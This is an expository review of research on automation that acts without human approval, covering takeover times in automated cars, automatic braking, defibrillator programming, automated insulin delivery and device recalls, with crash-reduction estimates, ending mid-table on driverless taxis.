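*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. On average, drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. They took less time if the situation was urgent, if the car alerted them by sound or vibration, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age made no consistent difference. Mentally demanding tasks also slow drivers, according to Liang and colleagues. Experimenters often create mental load with an *n-back* task, in which people compare each item in a series with the one *n* places earlier. *When Context Dominates* (2026) used a spoken 2-back task and then confronted drivers with a pedestrian or a crash.

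Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more where the mean is longer. A designer who tests attentive drivers and adds a fixed margin of, say, two seconds may cover nearly all of them, but far fewer drivers absorbed in their phones. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two members of the same team, points out that their analysis used averages, whereas collisions happen to the outliers.

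The effect of practice suggests that rehearsal would make car owners faster at taking over, but also that laboratory times underestimate how long unpractised owners would need. Participants in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* had a briefing and a ten-minute practice drive, then went through nine takeovers. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also staged nine, all on straight roads to reduce simulator sickness. An owner who must take over on a bend after the car has driven itself for months has had no such preparation. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

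Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel. Others measure it up to the first deliberate input, commonly a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The time to get hands on the wheel hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex, and a driver can hold the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. Neither measure shows how well the driver swerved.

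In the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time took over sooner but performed worse, partly because they overreacted. Drivers with more time took over later, controlled the car more steadily and had fewer accidents. These results suggest that drivers can take back the wheel before they understand the situation. A short takeover time in an urgent scenario therefore shows that the driver hurried, but is a poor measure of how much time the driver needed.

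Giving drivers more notice stops helping at some point, because they may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. For this to work, the car must be able to judge its driver well, and the method does not help when a hazard becomes visible too late, as the truck did.

The car's behavior after it asks the driver to take over may matter as much as the time it allows. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, and if they did not, the simulated car stopped driving itself. A car can instead start slowing down when it makes the request. In the truck example, braking gently at 2 m/s² from that moment would give the driver 3.8 seconds instead of 2.4 to begin braking fully, and the average driver would stop in time.

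### Warning, braking and blocking

The probability models predicted that a machine that acts would prevent more accidents than one that only warns. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) compared the two using ten students aged 21 to 24 in a moving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h around a motorway loop while answering a sum such as 2 + 3 aloud every three seconds, which made them less aware of the traffic.

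In one scenario, a lane closure forced the driver to pull out just as a faster car came up in the blind spot. In another, a fast car cut in from a closed lane and braked hard. Each driver faced each scenario twice without help, twice with a spoken warning, and twice with a machine that acted by itself. The machine cancelled the driver's steering in the first scenario and braked in the second.

| Help | Crashes when the driver pulled out | Crashes when another car cut in |
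|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Warning | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Machine acts | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Both the warning and automatic braking reduced crashes with the driver pulling out by more than chance would explain, but only automatic braking clearly did so for the car cutting in. With only ten drivers, the differences between the warning and automatic braking are too small to confirm or refute the models on that point. Every driver also did the unaided runs first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

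The drivers' opinions differed more clearly. They rated the warning and the cancelled steering as equally effective but found the cancelled steering significantly less acceptable. There was no such gap with automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan conjectured from later experiments of the same kind that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

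Another possible explanation is that the drivers may have disliked the surprise more than the loss of authority, since most drivers know what hard braking feels like but few have felt a steering wheel cancel their own movement. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) again compared warning, acting and no help, and found that participants accepted a machine that stepped in on its own as long as it could not surprise them. The machine should use soft protection, which drivers can push through, if they mind being overruled, and should announce its action at the moment it acts (level 6.5) if they mind being surprised. Inagaki and Itoh recommended trying both.

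In another simulator experiment, reported in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) found that soft protection and warnings were both effective overall. However, warnings sometimes failed, and drivers who reasoned wrongly about an uncertain situation could undo the benefit of soft protection. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, likewise describes how a driver may dismiss a warning for a reason that seems sensible but is wrong. For example, a driver who has just watched one car go past might assume that the warning was about that car and pull out in front of the next.

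In the 2007 and 2008 experiments, the computer was never wrong about the traffic or the driver. The participants' willingness to let it brake therefore shows only that they accepted automatic braking that made no such errors. A driver whose car has braked hard for a plastic bag might be less willing.

### Takeoffs, faults and trust

*Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) examined how errors affect people's trust in automation that can change its own level of automation and take over decisions when time is short. When the system took safety actions that nobody could stop, participants continued to trust it as long as it was right every time. If it was highly but not completely reliable, they tended to lower their trust ratings. This is awkward for emergency systems, because even the good detector in the earlier example produced about ten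 false activations for each correct one.

Trust also fell when participants disagreed with the automation and it was right. Such disagreements are likely in an emergency, because a fast machine may act on something the person has not yet noticed. Itoh and colleagues concluded that operators' awareness of the situation affects whether they accept this kind of automation. Explaining an automatic action may therefore be worthwhile even when it is too late for anyone to object.

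In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) confirmed by experiment that the "Go" or "Abort" message helps a pilot who keeps authority. But Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than they could be when authority could pass between person and computer.

Such advice can quickly go out of date. "Abort" is correct only until the aircraft reaches V1, so a pilot who reads it at the last instant may act on it too late. Inagaki and colleagues called this property *time-fragility*, argued that it may affect people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and proposed a display to make it visible. Because running off a simulated runway harms no one, their experiment cannot show whether real danger would make pilots hesitate more or obey the message faster.

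Other researchers have studied whether the person or the computer should decide when to switch the automation on. Participants in these laboratory studies usually do several jobs at once, such as tracking a target, monitoring a system and managing resources. Inagaki surveyed this work and found neither option better overall. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate the tracking. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving the choice to people might bring less benefit than leaving it to the computer when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. In a 1993 experiment, tired participants were less likely to turn the automation on even when the task called for it. An emergency changes workload abruptly, so Harris's results are more relevant here, and they favour letting the computer decide.

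### Watching a machine that usually works

Automation that works well changes its users' behaviour. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, measured this with 20 students using a simulated cruise control in heavy traffic. Each student did 17 trials of about three minutes and had to brake when the car ahead braked too hard for the cruise control to handle.

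The first three trials had no alert, and by the third the students took 1.62 seconds on average to brake. In the next seven trials, an alert sounded as soon as the car ahead braked hard, and the average fell to 1.29 seconds. In the eleventh trial, the car ahead braked hard but no alert sounded. The students took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than in the third trial, before they had received any alerts.

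The alerts sped up responses by a third of a second when they sounded, but a missed alert slowed them by a second. They would therefore shorten the average response time as long as they missed fewer than about one emergency in four. But average response time is a poor guide to safety, because a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second, and one very late stop may do more harm than several slightly earlier stops prevent.

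The size of the effect is uncertain. Ten of the 20 students averaged 3.25 seconds when the alert failed, so the other ten must have averaged about 2.0, although both groups had been treated the same up to that point. Such a large difference between the groups is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than the exact figure.

A failure made the students more careful, but only for a while. In the next trial, the system again failed to alert the group with the slower responses, and they braked after 1.73 seconds, nearly as fast as without the alert system. Before the first failure, 15 of 27 recorded comments showed students relying on the alerts to judge the situation. Afterwards only 6 of 28 did, while 20 described students judging for themselves and using the alerts as confirmation. Yet their ratings of the system recovered quickly once it worked again, and Inagaki and colleagues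 concluded that cars need a technical backup because drivers will not stay vigilant. The result gives some support to the cruise-control simulations' assumption that vigilance fades.

The experiment also exaggerates how fast people learn to rely on an emergency system, because an emergency came roughly every three minutes, while a driver on the road may wait years for one. Inagaki (2011) uses this point to distinguish *overtrust*, mistakenly believing a system is trustworthy, from *overreliance*, deciding to depend on it because of that belief. Someone who uses cruise control every day sees it work repeatedly and gains spare attention by relying on it. Emergency braking acts rarely and for only a few seconds, too briefly for drivers to do anything useful with the time, so Inagaki doubts that they would risk their lives to gain it.

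Japanese regulators worried more about overreliance. Inagaki writes that, for this reason, automatic brakes in Japan at the time only softened collisions instead of preventing them. Inagaki's argument assumes that drivers weigh the pros and cons before looking away from the road. But some may look away out of habit, and a person who believes the car will brake may text a little longer without deciding to rely on it.

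People who supervise a machine for hours face the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*, which means that those who only watch a process perform worse when they have to take control of it. Inagaki, citing a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris among others, lists fading manual skill, falling vigilance, and loss of *situation awareness* (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next). Automation often improves results while it works and makes recovery harder when it fails, so testing a design only in normal operation can make it look better than it is.

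Handing the task back to people from time to time should keep them in practice, and some experiments support this. But in a 1995 study, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Practice also doesn't help with tasks that no person can do in time, such as clearing a short circuit in a few hundredths of a second.

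Supervisors must also decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would deal only with exceptions. They taught controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of the future system to explore what this work would demand of them. Controllers in such a system would have little evidence of trouble early on, and by the time they had more, they might have too little time to act. Earlier and more reliable warning signs would ease this dilemma, but better training does not remove it.

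Even a supervisor with time to intervene may accept a wrong recommendation simply because a machine produced it, which is called *automation bias*. Cummings found signs of it when testing a simple decision aid for people who supervise the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missiles. The design analysis that led to the test also identified tasks that the Navy should not automate. An aid that makes one option easy to accept can turn human approval into a formality.

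In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. The agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, and they produce plans and results faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues draw on existing research and did not run an experiment. In one study they cite, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

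This work concerns mental overload more than physical deadlines. A developer can usually stop an agent and read the code, so some remedies that would be useless on the road are practical for software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses that make people think before they approve, and rotating supervisors before their attention fades. A ten-second pause is a minor delay for a developer, but the driver approaching the stationary truck had only four seconds.

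## Clinical trials of devices that treat patients automatically

Medicine is one of the few sectors with randomized trials of devices that act without human approval. These trials can measure real injuries, which simulator experiments cannot do because they put nobody in danger. Since chance decides which patients get the device, a large difference in deaths or injuries between the groups is probably due to the device. Researchers have run many such trials of implanted defibrillators, which have seconds to act, and automated insulin pumps, which usually have minutes or hours.

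### From heartbeat to shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire running into the heart. Its main purpose is to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and no longer pump blood. The patient faints within seconds and dies within minutes unless a shock restores the rhythm. The ICD delivers this shock automatically because an unconscious patient cannot approve it and an ambulance often arrives too late.

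The device works in five steps:

1. It senses each heartbeat and measures the time since the last one. At 200 beats a minute, the interval is 300 milliseconds.
2. It classifies the rhythm, mainly by speed. Doctors program one zone for ventricular tachycardia, which is fast but organised, and a higher one for fibrillation. Extra algorithms can check whether the fast rhythm comes from the upper chambers, in which case a shock is usually the wrong treatment.
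3. It waits to see whether the rhythm lasts for a programmed time or number of beats.
4. It may try antitachycardia pacing, a painless burst of small pulses slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm, which can interrupt it.
5. If that fails, it charges for several seconds and delivers a shock.

Doctors used to keep the third step short. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they thought low rate limits and quick detection were necessary to prevent sudden death, so they accepted more inappropriate shocks. An *inappropriate* treatment, the medical version of a false activation, is one given for a rhythm, such as a racing heart during exercise, that is not a dangerous ventricular one.

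### The trial that made defibrillators wait

MADIT-RIT, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, tested that assumption. It followed 1,500 patients for an average of 1.4 years. They had a high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one. All received a defibrillator, and only the settings differed, so the trial isolated the effect of how soon the device acted.

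| Settings | Patients | Wait before treatment | Inappropriate treatment | Appropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute; 1 second from 200 | 20% | 22% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 500 | No treatment below 200; 2.5 seconds from 200 | 4% | 9% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | 60 seconds at 170–199; 12 seconds at 200–249; 2.5 seconds from 250 | 5% | 6% | 21 (4.3%) |

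The treatment columns give the share of patients whose first treatment was of each type. With conventional settings, one patient in five received pacing or a shock as their first treatment for a rhythm that did not require it. The other two settings each reduced that share by about three-quarters or more.

The fall in *appropriate* treatments is more surprising. These treatments were responses to real ventricular arrhythmias, so a designer would count them as successes. If patients had needed them all, withholding more than half should have led to more fainting or death, but it did not. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) concludes that many of the slower arrhythmias stop by themselves. Counting correct detections is therefore a poor way to measure benefit when the danger may pass without treatment.

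Inagaki and Sheridan's braking model included one advantage of waiting: the machine gathers better evidence. A defibrillator also benefits from waiting because the abnormal heart rhythm may stop without a shock, whereas a stationary truck will remain in the path of an approaching car.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. The risk of death was 55% lower with high-rate settings than with conventional ones (95% confidence interval, 15% to 76%). It was 44% lower with delayed settings, but chance could explain that difference. The American College of Cardiology calls the mortality results hypothesis-generating. The investigators suggested that fewer inappropriate shocks meant less damage to heart muscle, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*. However, most of the treatments the new settings prevented were pacing, so the American College of Cardiology asks whether pacing does harm. Two years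 later, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (2014) still described the cause of the lower mortality as incompletely evaluated.

Other studies suggest that waiting is safe. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, a randomised trial in which devices acted after either 18 of 24 heartbeats or 30 of 40 were too fast. At 200 beats a minute, these settings mean a wait of at least 5.4 or 9 seconds. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of patients a year received inappropriate treatment, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry shows that such settings can work, but it had no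 comparison group, so it cannot show that they are better than others.

MADIT-RIT supports a wait before treatment that shortens as the danger grows. Even its delayed settings allowed only 2.5 seconds at 250 beats a minute or more, where the rhythm is most likely to kill. The results apply best to patients like those in the trial. Someone who has already survived a dangerous arrhythmia is more likely to have another, and a rhythm too slow to trigger the device may still harm them.

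### What doctors program now

Cardiologists changed the settings of implantable defibrillators after the MADIT-RIT trial. In an editorial published with the trial, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic urged doctors to favour waiting over quick detection and treatment. *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, which analyses Japanese registries, gives the settings before and after the trial. The fibrillation zone used to start at 185 to 200 beats a minute, and the recommended start rose to between 200 and 250. The tachycardia zone used to start at 150 to 170, and the new advice was to start it at 170 or above and either wait 60 seconds before treating or only monitor.

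A 2015 consensus statement from four heart-rhythm societies similarly recommends that, in patients who have never had a dangerous arrhythmia, devices treat only rhythms above a limit set between 185 and 200 beats a minute, and only after they have lasted 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats.

A new recommendation does not change the settings of a device that is already implanted. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that far more patients had older devices with the original settings than received a new device each year. Until a doctor reprogrammed them, those older devices kept using settings based on a theory that the trials had overturned.

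### How a pump decides on a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Injecting too much insulin causes *hypoglycaemia*, or low glucose, which can lead to seizures and unconsciousness, while injecting too little causes high glucose and eventually ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Both usually take longer than seconds to develop, but a person who is asleep may not respond at all. The case for automation therefore rests partly on the need to respond in time and partly on the work of adjusting insulin day and night for life.

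An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor under the skin, an algorithm and a pump. The sensor sends a reading every few minutes, and the algorithm predicts glucose levels and adjusts the flow of insulin. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* describes one such algorithm, CamAPS FX, which runs on a phone. It starts from the user's weight and total daily insulin, then keeps updating its estimate of how strongly insulin affects that person. By default, it aims for a glucose level of 104 mg/dL.

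Designers also limit what the algorithm may do. Control-IQ, a system based on research at the University of Virginia, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and stops the background flow of insulin if it expects glucose to fall too low. If it expects glucose above 180 mg/dL, it can add a correction dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount. This caution makes sense because the algorithm can add more insulin after too small a dose, but after too large a dose it can only stop delivery and wait.

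Insulin is also slow, so glucose from food can reach the blood before insulin injected at the first bite has much effect. This is why most systems are *hybrid*, meaning that they adjust the background flow of insulin but users must announce meals and usually approve a dose before eating. Announcing a meal gives the system more time to respond.

In a small trial, *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, adults ate a standard meal without a meal dose of insulin, and CamAPS FX controlled their insulin automatically. Over eight hours, the 17 participants included in the analysis spent only 40% of the time in the target glucose range with standard insulin and 49% with a faster-acting kind, a difference that could be due to chance. Faster computing would not have helped much, because the delay came from the time insulin takes to act.

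The meal announcement can be approximate, however. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* compared counting carbohydrates with choosing from a few personalized meal sizes, in 46 people aged 12 to 20. Glucose was in the target range 70.7% of the time with counting and 69.9% with the meal sizes, and it was low 1.9% and 1.8% of the time, respectively.

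### What automated insulin achieves

Trials usually measure *time in range*, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). *6 Month Randomized Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in T1DM*, by Brown and colleagues, reports the best-known trial of Control-IQ. The trial assigned 168 patients, in a 2:1 ratio, to the automated system or to a sensor and a pump that they controlled themselves. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Automation also reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 0.9 percentage points, about 13 minutes a day.

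That second figure matters because a pump could raise time in range by giving more insulin, which could also cause more lows. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. To make the trial resemble ordinary use, researchers did not monitor the devices remotely, according to UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology*.

The next step is a *fully closed loop*, which needs no meal announcements. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, tested one in 73 adults with type 1 diabetes. All used an open-source system with announcements for 12 weeks, then half stopped announcing meals for another 12. At the end, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without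 announcements, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.2 points (an hour and a half a day) to a small gain.

This looks much better than the result of the missed-meal experiment, but that experiment covered only the eight hours around one meal, while Wilkinson and colleagues also counted nights. Their system was also built to react quickly to unannounced meals. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system delivers many small doses as soon as glucose climbs unexpectedly, and must cut back just as fast when the rise ends. The paper also describes a trial in which 16 adolescents spent three days in each of three modes. Participants spent 1.05% of the time below 54 mg/dL, a more dangerous level, when they entered carbohydrates and 0.0% when they announced nothing. The trial was too small and short to show more than that lows were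 not an obvious problem.

Fully closed loops are also reaching the market. CamAPS Liberty, a mode that requires no carbohydrate counting or meal doses, received European approval for type 1 diabetes in January 2026, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature within CamAPS FX*. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that most systems still need users to announce meals and exercise, and introduces a new consensus on what a system must achieve to count as fully closed.

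In type 2 diabetes, many people still make some insulin, which gives the algorithm more room for error. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automation raised time in range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that a fully closed system kept 26 people on dialysis, whose glucose is hard to control, in range 52.8% of the time, against 37.7% with ordinary insulin treatment. Their glucose was low 0.1% of the time, against 0.2%. The only severe episode of low glucose during use of the system happened while the algorithm was not running. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, is enrolling up to 350 adults in a trial of its own fully closed system and plans to launch it in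 2028.

### When the sensor is wrong

As in aircraft, an algorithm that works as intended can still cause harm if its sensor is wrong. If an insulin pump's glucose sensor reads too low, the pump withholds insulin the patient needs. If it reads too high, the pump delivers insulin that may cause dangerously low blood sugar.

In November 2025, Abbott told users to discard certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that gave falsely low readings. By 7 January 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The fault affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. The FDA describes harm through people's own decisions, such as eating too much or skipping insulin. A person who trusts a wrong reading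 makes the same mistake as a pump, so these deaths do not show that automation is more dangerous than manual control.

The sensor's alarms offer little protection against false readings because they rely on those same readings. The FDA advised using a fingerstick blood test whenever readings did not match symptoms. This works because the test's errors are independent of the sensor's.

Automated dosing can also go wrong when sensor data are missing. One version of the Control-IQ+ software misjudged the glucose trend if the sensor lost contact while glucose was above 255 mg/dL, and could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists only 63 units, and the manufacturer, Tandem, told users to turn the automation off. A second recall later that year covered a defect that could trigger an unexpected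 automatic dose when the pumps were used with a particular sensor. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists 122,958 units. This was a common-cause failure because the pumps ran identical software, although the FDA gave the recall a less serious class than the first.

Many pumps limit the harm by switching to a preset flow of insulin when they lose the sensor. This is safer than guessing, but it still has risks. In March 2026, Beta Bionics corrected 1,080 of its iLet pumps because delayed readings could switch them to dosing without the sensor. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026), the pump then gives only background and meal doses, and it doesn't correct high blood sugar or stop insulin for low blood sugar unless the user enters a blood test result.

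Some systems also raise an alert when glucose does not respond to insulin as expected. Such an alert can reveal a leak, but the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* warns that leaking Omnipod pods may deliver too little insulin without triggering an alert.

An insulin pump cannot safely stop delivery for long. Tandem's Mobi pump has a safety check for blockages, and some units detected blockages that did not exist. They then suspended insulin until the user, who might be asleep, acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths from these false detections, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

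### Rare faults and lost skills

The trials were very unlikely to reveal these faults. In Brown's trial, about 112 people used Control-IQ for six months, a total of 56 person-years. None had severe hypoglycaemia in that time, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about five cases per 100 person-years. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in the trial. Later software can also introduce defects that the tested version did not have.

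Pooling trials helps only a little in comparing the rates of severe events. *Closed-loop systems* lists these events for the main trials, including six with a total of 600 participants: four of CamAPS FX, one of Control-IQ in young children, and Brown's. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred seven times with automation and six times without. Ketoacidosis occurred five times with automation and never without. In Brown's trial, it was caused by a problem with the equipment that carries insulin from the pump. The difference in ketoacidosis could still be due to chance, particularly as Brown's trial put twice as many people in the automated group as in the control group, but it is a reason to monitor much larger populations for interrupted insulin delivery. Recall reports cover such populations, but they count injuries without giving the rate among users or showing what would have happened under manual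 control.

People with diabetes may get worse at counting carbohydrates, calculating doses and recognising wrong readings if a machine does this work for years. Patients with a defibrillator have no comparable skill to lose, since nobody can shock their own heart back into rhythm. Most of the insulin trials lasted between a few weeks and six months. Some returned participants to their old treatment afterwards, but after only 20 days or eight weeks with the machine, which is too soon for these skills to fade much. Lal and colleagues expect users to remain responsible for equipment failures even when a system needs no announcements of any kind. A user whose pump fails may then have to calculate and inject doses by hand for the first time in years.

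## The safety record of automatic cars and aircraft

The evidence about cars and aircraft comes mostly from ordinary use, because nobody assigns drivers at random to cars with and without automatic brakes. That gives researchers far more data than any insulin trial, but the accidents that machines prevent leave no record, so researchers have to estimate how many there were.

### Counting accidents that did not happen

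Police records show which cars crashed but seldom how far each car had driven. Studies of automatic braking often get around this by comparing two types of crash. The brake should stop a car from running into the one ahead, but it should make little difference to how often other drivers run into that car from behind. Hits from behind therefore indicate how much time the car spends in traffic. If *A* is the number of crashes the system should prevent and *B* the number it should not affect, then

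reduction = 1 − (*A*/*B* with the system) ÷ (*A*/*B* without it)

Suppose cars without the brake ran into other vehicles 1,000 times and cars with it did so 510 times, while each group was hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratio of crashes into other vehicles to hits from behind falls from 1 to 0.51, a reduction of 49%.

The method uses hits from behind to correct for mileage, but it doesn't correct for how carefully people drive. A cautious driver seldom hits the car ahead but may be hit from behind as often as anyone else, so if cautious people are more likely to buy automatic braking, the method attributes the effect of their caution to the brake. Automatic braking can also change the number of hits from behind. If it made cars stop so abruptly that these rose by 10%, a 44% reduction in crashes into the car ahead would appear to be 49%.

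When an operator publishes its mileage, researchers can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same area. The main weakness of this comparison is that the two groups report different crashes. A driverless taxi company may have to report a scratched bumper that a private driver would not mention to the police.

Fighter jets are too few, and crash too rarely, for either method to work well. Air forces instead review individual incidents and count the aircraft that would have hit the ground without the automatic system. Reviewers must judge what the pilot would have done without help, and such judgements can mislead. In the MADIT-RIT trial, for example, more than half of the defibrillator treatments classed as "appropriate" proved unnecessary.

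### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic brake should act early enough to stop the car, but not while the driver is still about to avoid the collision. At higher speeds it cannot always do both. If the car ahead is stationary, braking must begin when the time to collision is at least *v*/2*a*, where *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration. At 8 m/s², this is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. The driver could also swerve, and moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, so at 100 km/h the brake must act while the driver still has time to swerve.

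At 50 km/h, the last moment to avoid a collision by braking is also the last moment to avoid it by steering, so the system can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still stop the car. If it waited that long at 100 km/h, the car would hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h. To stop in time, the system has to brake while the driver may still be planning to pull out and overtake. Some activations that drivers call false happen this way, when the danger is real but the driver has it under control.

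The largest study of how well automatic emergency braking works comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car makers and NHTSA pool their data and the non-profit research organisation MITRE analyses it. The study matched equipment records with police reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025). MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports a reduction of 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

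The rise in the estimated benefit is some evidence that cautious buyers don't explain the result. By 2021 many makers fitted the brake to nearly every car, so owners no longer had to choose it. If the benefit came from buyers' caution, the estimate should have shrunk. Newer cars also differ from older ones in other ways, so the six extra points may not all be due to better brakes.

European evidence is older and points to a smaller effect. In 2015, Brian Fildes and colleagues pooled data from Australia and several European countries and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes among cars with early automatic brakes that worked only at low speed.

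Field data can also test the prediction that automatic braking prevents more accidents than warnings do. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reported that a warning alone cut the rate at which cars ran into the one ahead by 27%, and a warning with automatic braking cut it by 50%. If the two groups of cars and drivers were otherwise alike, warnings alone prevented 54% as many of these crashes as warnings with braking. Changing the assumed share of drivers who heed a warning from 70% to 54% lowers the theory section's threshold for automatic braking from 34 to 22.

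Results for pedestrians are much weaker. MITRE's study found 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the first statistically significant effect of this kind that PARTS had measured. Cicchino's 2022 study of pedestrian crashes found a larger reduction, 27%, but no sign of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. The result for unlit roads is important because about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Pedestrians are also harder to anticipate than a car in the same lane, and may step into the road when there is little time left to respond.

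False braking is harder to measure than crashes because a needless stop leaves no police report unless someone runs into the car. CarExpert mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models but doesn't say how often it happens, and complaints to regulators don't show this either. In 2024, NHTSA widened an investigation to cover about three million Hondas after owners complained of braking for no reason. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in the United States after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking, a common-cause failure like those in insulin pumps. None of these sources gives the false-activation rate that the theory requires, so the case for automatic braking rests on the measured fall in crashes.

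Regulators are nevertheless asking for stronger braking. Australia has required automatic emergency braking on every new car since March 2025. In the United States, NHTSA's 2024 rule goes further by requiring new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. Makers have until 2029 to comply, though a proposed delay would extend this to 2031. The main US car makers' association has argued that the rule would force cars to brake long before drivers expect it, and so cause rear-end crashes. The calculation above supports the first half of that claim at 100 km/h. Testing the second half would require crash data, and a study that uses hits from behind as its control could not do it.

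### Driverless taxis against human drivers

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The increase mostly reflects a growing fleet, and calculating a crash rate requires the fleet's mileage.

Waymo's regularly updated *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) at IIHS, independently compares 50 million of Waymo's earlier driverless miles with human driving. Both exclude freeways from the human driving data.

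| Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
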